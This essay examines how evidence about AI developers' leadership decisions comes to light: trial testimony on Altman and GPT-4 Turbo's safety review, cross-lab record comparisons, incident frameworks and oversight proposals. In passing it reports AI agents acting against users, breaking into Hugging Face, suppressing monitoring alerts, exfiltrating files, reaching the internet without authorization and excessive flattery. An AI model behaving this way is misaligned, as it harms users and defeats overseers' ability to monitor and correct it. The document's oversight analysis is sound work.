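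News reports can also misstate whom a quotation is about. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Murati accused Musk of "creating chaos" among OpenAI's executives. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she said it about Altman. Khaleej Times is almost certainly right, since Murati was describing her work under Altman, years after Musk had left.

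### The witnesses

The table applies the five questions to the people who testified about Altman's candor or the safety reviews. The court played video of depositions that Murati, Toner and McCauley gave in 2025. Altman and Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified in person in May 2026.

| Witness | Present? | Record from the time | Interest | Independent support | Who selected the evidence |
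|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murati | Yes for GPT-4 Turbo: she spoke to both Altman and Kwon | Her screenshots | Runs a rival company, but wanted Altman to stay in 2023 | None public from Kwon | She chose the screenshots; lawyers chose the video excerpts |
| McCauley | Not for GPT-4 Turbo; for India, she attended the board meeting where Altman did not mention the test | She saw the screenshots before the firing | Has her vote to fire Altman to defend | Campbell on India; only Murati's material on GPT-4 Turbo | Lawyers wrote the questions, and she mostly agreed |
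| Toner | Not for the talk with Murati; she was on the board that Altman was supposed to inform | The memo and screenshots | Also has her vote to defend | McCauley and Zilis on the board's lack of information | Lawyers chose about an hour of video |
| Campbell | Worked at OpenAI, but had no known part in the Indian decision | None public | Left because the safety work she wanted to do was ending | McCauley on India | Musk called her, and OpenAI cross-examined her |
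| Altman | Yes for GPT-4 Turbo | None public that supports him on this point | Defendant, with his job and reputation at stake | None public on this point | Lawyers for both sides questioned him |

McCauley, Toner and Sutskever all add weight to the accusation about GPT-4 Turbo, but they are not three independent sources. Sutskever got the story and the screenshots from Murati and put them in a memo that McCauley and Toner read. All of them could have been sincere and wrong if Murati had misunderstood the episode.

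The testimony about India may be more independent. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports Campbell's testimony that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 there through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She did not consider that model very risky, but wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents before its models became more powerful. The modesty of her claim makes it more credible. Still, neither woman is known to have taken part in the decision, and both could have learned about the test from the same colleagues.

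Toner witnessed directly how little Altman told the board about another release. Robertson and colleagues reported that she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not knowing much. She also said the Deployment Safety Board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If she is right, the Deployment Safety Board's approval was not strong evidence that a model was safe, and a missing review does not show that a model was dangerous.

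### What cross-examination added

Cross-examination can expose a weak account, but only on the points the lawyer raises. OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to say that in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's company. She also agreed that developing AI required huge amounts of computing power, like that supplied by Microsoft, but added that while commercial products needed it, the mission might not. None of these reported answers contradicted what she had said about India.

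Campbell had also signed the letter calling for Altman's return. She told the jury she signed it because she thought OpenAI might otherwise fall apart and its staff might end up at Microsoft, which she trusted even less on safety. Her signature is evidence that she wanted him back, but not that she trusted him. An investigator who had only the letter could easily have counted her as one of his supporters.

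Molo began his cross-examination of Altman by asking whether Altman was "completely trustworthy". Altman said he believed so, and later said that he typically told the truth but had told the occasional lie, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). These answers are almost no evidence of what he told Murati in 2023, since honest and dishonest people could both have given them.

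Gold and Delouya report in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that when Molo asked Altman about former directors' accusations, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of it. Neither their article nor the Bloomberg and Daily Journal reports include an answer from him about GPT-4 Turbo. An investigator should not treat the missing answer as an admission, because news reports leave out most of a day's testimony and Altman may not have been asked about that claim. The full trial transcript would show whether he was.

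Altman disputed the board's explanation for the firing. He doubted that a lack of candor was the full reason and pointed out that "they asked me to come back the next morning". That request is evidence that the directors wavered, but they could have believed he was dishonest and still wanted him back once the company seemed to be collapsing. Murati told him in a text on the Monday that the directors had explained all their reasons to her and were convinced that he had to go.

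### Why Murati wanted Altman to stay

Murati is the key witness on GPT-4 Turbo, so it matters that she did not want the directors to fire Altman. She testified that she wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the board for a fuller justification. She said the directors hadn't followed a process she could trust, and that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She was the first to sign the employees' letter demanding his return.

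This makes it less likely that she invented the story to get rid of him. In a document dated September 30, 2022, she wrote that Altman's constant panic created chaos and that he discussed problems with other people instead of her. She apparently shared the document with him, which suggests she was willing to criticize him directly a year before the firing. But these complaints were about his management and do not support the specific claim about the lawyers.

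Murati's behavior in 2023 is hard to interpret. She gave Sutskever much of the evidence for his memo accusing Altman, then supported Altman. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. She described Murati as "remarkably passive" after the firing, and said Murati had no interest in telling her team how much the conversations about those concerns had influenced the directors.

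Toner has a reason to emphasize Murati's role in Altman's firing, because the firing failed and sharing responsibility makes the directors look less isolated. Murati led many of the employees who were furious about the firing, so she has a reason to play her role down. Both could still be accurate about the facts. Murati may have wanted the directors to make Altman change how he managed people, and been shocked when they used her complaints to dismiss him. She testified that her criticism was "completely management related". Any messages in which she told Sutskever or a director what outcome she wanted would help confirm this.

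By the time of her deposition, Murati ran a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, and had more to gain from damaging Altman. The screenshots are important because they date from when she was still his chief technology officer, so she could not have created them to help her new company.

### Did Altman misstate the lawyers' advice?

According to Murati, Altman told her that the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Peters reports that she then asked Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and confirmed that his version differed from Altman's. She said she sent the model through the board's review as a precaution.

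If Murati is right, Altman gave her a different account from Kwon's. Peters' article calls this a lie, but it was one only if Altman knew his statement was false. When the lawyer asked Murati whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No", but that was partly an inference, since she had not heard what Kwon told Altman.

At least four explanations fit her testimony:

- Kwon told Altman that the model needed a review, and Altman told Murati the opposite.
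- Kwon gave Altman a qualified answer, and Altman heard only the part he liked.
- Kwon told Altman that a review was unnecessary, then became more cautious when Murati asked.
- Altman was relying on another lawyer.

The last one is less far-fetched than it may seem. Eddy asked Sutskever whether he was sure Kwon was still general counsel at the time, and Sutskever could not remember Kwon's title. But Sutskever named the section of his memo after Kwon's opinion, not the legal department's, which suggests Altman had mentioned Kwon by name.

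A misunderstanding could plausibly explain one conversation, but it is a less likely explanation if Altman repeatedly made convenient mistakes about approvals, as the directors believed he did. The directors needed to establish each episode separately before treating them as a pattern, and there is little sign that they did. Sutskever could not recall any discussion with them about interviewing the people named in the memo.

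The table sets out how the main claims stand.

| Claim | Where it stands | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman told Murati that lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo needed no review | Strong support from a direct witness and, according to McCauley, from screenshots | The full message thread, or Altman's sworn answer |
| Kwon disagreed with what Altman had told her | Good support, but only from Murati | Kwon's reply to her, or his testimony |
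| Altman knew that his statement was false | Unknown | Messages between Altman and Kwon from before he spoke to Murati |
| OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review | Disputed: Molo asserted it, but Murati's testimony points the other way | The Deployment Safety Board's file, with the date of its decision |
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the review | Good support from several people, with unclear sources | The board's file and Microsoft's launch records |
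| Altman knew about the Indian test when he met the directors | Unknown | Messages to Altman from before that meeting |
| Altman told the directors that all three GPT-4 enhancements had approval when they did not | Some support from McCauley, who agreed with a lawyer's description | Notes or minutes of what he said, and the approval for each enhancement |

OpenAI might claim privilege over Kwon's messages to Altman, but not over the date of the review. The date matters because, in Peters's report of her testimony, Murati does not say whether the review finished before the release. If it finished afterwards, Murati and Molo could both be right.

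The evidence favors Murati on the narrow question. She was there, she apparently kept records, and she checked with Kwon at the time. The case that Altman deliberately deceived her is weaker and depends mostly on how one judges his behavior in general.

### Was the firing about safety?

Two accounts of Altman's firing appear to conflict. WilmerHale found that the directors did not fire him over concerns about product safety or security, but McCauley agreed that three disputes involving safety reviews had contributed to her decision.

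Accounts that seem to conflict may describe different concerns. A director can object to a false statement about a safety review without thinking that the model is dangerous. McCauley grouped her concerns about Altman into resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior staff. Neither she nor Toner appears to have testified that she voted to fire Altman because GPT-4 Turbo, or the version that Microsoft tested in India, was unsafe.

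Other items on McCauley's list did not concern products. She agreed that Altman had misrepresented her as saying that Toner should obviously leave the board. McCauley knew firsthand what she had said, but she would have needed someone else to tell her what Altman had claimed. A director deciding whether to trust Altman may have found this more persuasive than a secondhand story about lawyers.

Safety also mattered to McCauley, who testified that the directors doubted whether they could oversee the company at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". She said the failure to add an AI safety expert to the board had made their concerns worse. The directors seem to have worried that they couldn't rely on Altman's word when a more dangerous model came along. WilmerHale could reasonably classify that as a loss of trust, but OpenAI's summary could leave readers thinking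 safety had played no part.

The two accounts would contradict each other if a director had told WilmerHale that product safety was a reason for the firing. Sutskever testified that the firm interviewed him, but the interview notes are not public.

McCauley also had doubts about whether the people overseeing the review were impartial. She testified that Altman had previously proposed Bret Taylor, one of the two directors in charge of it, as a board member. She also recalled hearing that Taylor had told D'Angelo he had known Altman for a long time and had many connections to him. She learned of this through D'Angelo, who could confirm it. When Eddy asked Sutskever, he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or his colleague Larry Summers, but he said he had been too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

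The most useful evidence about the directors' reasons would be what they wrote to each other before November 16, 2023, when they signed the document dismissing Altman. WilmerHale's finding is accurate if they discussed the missing reviews mainly as examples of dishonesty, but wrong or badly incomplete if they discussed what an unreviewed model might do to its users.

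## Which decisions remain out of reach, and what would change that?

Outsiders can argue over what Altman told Murati about GPT-4 Turbo because Musk sued OpenAI and his lawyers questioned both of them under oath. They have no testimony or messages about any similar conversation between Google DeepMind executives about a Gemini model.

The table compares what is public about leadership at six developers. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is the Chinese example. "None known" is the least certain entry, because a court file can contain a document that no journalist has noticed.

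| Developer | Sworn executive testimony | Internal messages | Board papers | Published review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Extensive, from Altman, Brockman, Murati, Sutskever and former directors | Many from the Musk case, plus leaks | Some, about the 2023 firing | A short summary of WilmerHale's findings; an outside report on the Hugging Face agents |
| Anthropic | Little; the case over pirated books settled before trial | A few, quoted in a copyright ruling | None known | An outside review of a 2025 risk report |
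| Google DeepMind | Some from antitrust cases, including that of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in 2025 | Some, mainly about search and distribution deals | None known | None known |
| Meta | Zuckerberg's deposition about pirated books | Several, about chatbots and training data | None known | None known |
| xAI | A former finance chief's declaration; Musk's testimony, mainly about OpenAI | Few; OpenAI alleges that xAI destroyed many | None known | None known |
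| Alibaba | None known | None known | None known | None known |

Lawsuits and leaks explain most of these differences. OpenAI's archive is large because a wealthy co-founder took the company to trial. Google's executives have testified mostly because the US government challenged its monopoly in search, so they seldom had to explain why they thought a model was safe to release. Even basic information about how an Alibaba model behaves can come from a competitor. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) mentions that Cohere, a Canadian developer, said Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. Cohere's claim does not show who at Alibaba approved the model.

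Outsiders can rarely connect an executive to a safety decision at any AI developer except OpenAI, but the thin record at the others is not evidence that they behaved better. Misbehaving agents were a problem across the industry. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a May 2026 METR report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

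Evidence that favors a company is also uneven. According to Not For Private Gain, Zico Kolter testified that nobody pushed back on the two delays OpenAI's safety committee requested. The dates and reasons are not public. No director of Anthropic, Google or Meta is known to have answered the same question under oath, so it is hard to tell whether two requests is a lot.

Comparing voluntary disclosures can also mislead, because a developer that never searches its transcripts has no findings from them to disclose and might look more careful than one that does. Anthropic disclosed that contractors had held about 133 million chats with its models while filters against biological weapons were off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic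 then searched the raw transcripts with a model, which marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing, and staff who read the 62 found no clearly concerning misuse.

The record of OpenAI's leadership decisions will probably keep growing faster than any other developer's. On November 16, 2026, California sued the company over the Hugging Face break-in, which the state calls one of at least 80 cyber incidents. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). To prove that, the state will need evidence of what OpenAI's leaders knew and chose, and it seems to have obtained little so far. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering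 of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted external communications. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, the state can ask again in discovery.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That is a fair point about the models. But because the lawsuit targets only OpenAI, it may reveal a lot about how OpenAI's leaders responded to the problem and very little about how their competitors did.

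### How late the evidence arrives

| Event | When it happened | When the public learned | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic co-founder downloads pirated books | 2021 | By June 2025 | Lawsuit |
| Altman signs papers that let OpenAI cancel former employees' equity | April 2023 | May 2024 | Leak |
| Altman allegedly tells Murati that lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip a review | 2023 | 2026 | Lawsuit |
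| Zuckerberg reportedly rejects parental controls for Meta's chatbots | By March 2024 | January 2026 | State lawsuit |
| OpenAI executives tell worried employees that tests must move fast | Months before July 2026 | September 2026 | Leak |

In these examples, evidence from lawsuits took roughly two to four years to reach the public, while leaks took about a year or less. The typical delay is probably longer, because the examples can't include decisions that are still secret.

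Sometimes part of the delay occurs before the company knows about an incident. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet without authorization. One took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

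By the time the evidence comes out, witnesses may have left, messages may be gone and the deadline to sue may have passed. The models have also changed by then. In May 2026, jurors watched Murati describe how Altman had handled the review of GPT-4 Turbo, while OpenAI's leaders were making decisions about far more capable models. That same month, OpenAI's agents were already using message boards without permission.

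### What incident frameworks ask for

Investigators who work from such uneven records can make two opposite mistakes. They may describe the technical causes of an incident in detail but leave out the executives' decisions, as they would have to if they relied on the August 2026 reports on Hugging Face. Or they may read OpenAI's large archive and conclude that its leaders are unusually bad, or that every AI developer works the same way.

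Published frameworks for analyzing AI incidents do little to prevent the first mistake. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort causes into three groups:

- system factors, such as flawed training data
- contextual factors, such as a web page with malicious instructions that an agent reads
- cognitive errors, such as an agent misunderstanding a request

"Incident Analysis for AI Agents" recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used. Its recommendations don't include board minutes, budgets or the name of whoever approved a release. But the paper mentions a method from aviation that does consider management, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which has four levels, from unsafe acts by individuals up to organizational influences.

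Ezell and colleagues' technical framework has no category for a company's decision to release a model despite testers' doubts, although one of their own examples involved such a decision. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in a way that made it excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues treat this as a system factor because OpenAI thought that several changes to the model's training had combined badly. OpenAI also reported that some expert testers had found the model's behavior slightly off before the release, and that it went ahead because users in trials had liked the model.

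*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to covering management. It recommends that companies log deployment approvals and document changes to safeguards and oversight. Its template for incident reports has a box for "governance or policy gaps", but someone could tick it without naming a decision or a person. The paper doesn't ask for board or budget records.

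Their monitoring guidelines also apply only after a company has deployed a system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so the guidelines might not have covered them.

It makes sense to concentrate on technical records, because engineers need logs to fix a fault and a company will hand over a log more readily than a board paper. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability already discourages full reporting. But to find out why a known weakness went unfixed, an investigator also needs the warnings, the names of the people who received them, and any requests for staff or computing power that managers refused. A release date set before testing had finished would also be relevant.

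### Five proposals

| Proposal | Gap it would fill | Who proposes it | Legal status in December 2026 | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An independent investigator with subpoena power | Documents and testimony that companies won't volunteer | Senator Edward Markey | A bill in Congress | It could recommend changes but not require them |
| Deep access for outside researchers after an incident | Why the models misbehaved | METR | Voluntary | Every outsider with access is another way for secrets to leak |
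| Embedded outside auditors | How a developer tests and monitors its models before an incident | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised them | Agreements between developers and auditors | The developer sets the terms |
| A duty to record who approved a release and why | Names and reasons, even when nothing goes wrong | Sidhu and colleagues, in part | Partly covered by EU rules | Leaders may write a tidy record and decide elsewhere |
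| Publication of board-commissioned reviews | Findings about executives' conduct | No prominent sponsor | No general duty, though an authority can sometimes order it | Boards may commission fewer or narrower reviews |

### An investigator with subpoena power

Markey, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, the board could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings, but it could not regulate. It would look for organizational as well as technical causes and study near-misses. A bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board followed in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

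AI developers can easily refuse requests made without a subpoena. Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI on August 10 asking for logs of its recent incidents. On September 2 he wrote again to complain that OpenAI had replied without releasing them (Casar 2026).

Investigators may not need a subpoena if a company cooperates. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of US officials and private experts, had no subpoena power when it investigated how hackers linked to China had read American officials' emails on Microsoft's systems. Microsoft cooperated, and the board's 2024 report attributed the breach to the company's avoidable errors and a culture that gave security too little priority. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025. A board created by Congress would be harder to shut down.

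Markey's board would cover major cybersecurity incidents. The Hugging Face break-in might qualify, but a chatbot encouraging a suicide probably wouldn't, and neither would executives skipping a safety review if no one was hurt.

The best-known model for such a board is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that one cause was a decision by the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to let helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards to separate them from airplanes. It also blamed the FAA's failure to review data and act on recommendations to move the helicopters (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*). This case shows that an independent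 investigator can name a management decision as a cause of a disaster.

The NTSB can't make anyone act on its findings. It has recommended since 2008 that aircraft carry equipment that shows pilots the location of nearby traffic, according to WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down'* (2026). In late July 2026, the House and Senate were still negotiating over competing bills. Even so, the public knows what the NTSB found and can ask why nobody has acted on it.

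### Outside auditors

After the Hugging Face break-in, METR proposed that independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants these researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. That access would help explain how training led to the agents' behavior. The interviews might also lead researchers to managers, but METR's main questions are about the models and whether the developer's fixes would work.

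Developers worry that outside researchers could pass secrets to rivals, and attackers could also steal secrets from the researchers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March someone had stolen one of its access keys for public models. In May, attackers tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed, and METR increased its spending on security. In a pilot at OpenAI that summer, researchers from METR and Redwood Research used only company devices that never left the building, which reduces this risk.

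The pilot also shows why access alone does not inform the public. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood Research had agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers had no independent right to disclose what it removed.

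On September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its incidents. Three days later, Altman publicly promised outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". In their letter the next month, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep that promise and not to use their firing as a pretext for ending partnerships with outside evaluators.

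On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. The terms, as described by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are these:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.
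- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run of one type. OpenAI acknowledged that this is narrower than what METR had proposed.
- Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

These terms give the assessors much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no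 standard for embedded assessments exists yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. OpenAI says the program supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The agreements still determine what each assessor can see.

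As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The most relevant plan for studying leadership is a second Transluce assessment in early 2027, which is supposed to include information on how test results inform release decisions.

An outside review can draw on more than technical data. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, the company gave it internal materials and written answers to questions, and let it interview key employees. An auditor with similar access could ask who received a test result before a release and whether anyone argued for a delay.

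### Recording approvals

The proposals so far help outsiders obtain existing records. A duty to record approvals would create new records, including for ordinary releases that never lead to a lawsuit.

The EU's code of practice comes closest to such a duty. Developers that sign it must send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable and how they decided to go ahead. But the report doesn't have to name the people who decided, and the public may never see it. California's SB 53 gives some legal weight to a promise to document decisions if a large developer includes it in its published safety framework, but the developer can leave that promise out.

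A useful record could be a single page stating who approved the release, the date, which test results they had seen, any objections, and why they went ahead. Records should also cover decisions to restart a test after a security problem, such as OpenAI's July 7 decision.

Executives who know regulators may read the page will probably have lawyers help write it, and may discuss their real reasons on the phone. Even so, a signed page would stop an executive from later claiming that someone else made the decision. It would also help an investigator notice when the stated reason doesn't match the messages from that week.

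Publishing board-commissioned reviews would help with the most sensitive cases, in which executives are under suspicion. Regulators could require publication as a condition of a permit or settlement. A general law requiring publication would give boards a reason not to commission reviews at all.

### Candor and blame

Aviation separates safety investigations from liability because people who fear being sued or fired say less. Under the international rules, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent another accident. US law prohibits people who sue for damages from using the NTSB's report as evidence, though they can still question the same witnesses and obtain the same documents. Pilots can also report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the FAA waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days.

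AI developers have no comparable protection, and California's lawsuit shows that what they disclose can be used against them. According to the Associated Press, the complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably advise against publishing such findings. Wijk and colleagues had a similar worry about the effect of their own report.

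The argument for protection is strongest for junior staff. The on-call responders at OpenAI who gave the June 27 advice could explain what they had seen and why it seemed harmless. They are more likely to be honest if the answer won't get them fired or sued. The argument is weaker for an executive who ignored a warning to meet a release date, because liability is partly meant to deter that kind of choice. Executives are also likely to bring lawyers to an interview whatever the rules.

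Congress could protect what people tell a safety board while still letting courts obtain emails, approvals and test results from the time of a decision. This would keep the best evidence available for lawsuits and still give staff a reason to talk. The main risk is that leaders would write down even less, so the law would also need to include a duty to record approvals. Even then, American investigators would have little chance of questioning Alibaba's executives in Hangzhou.
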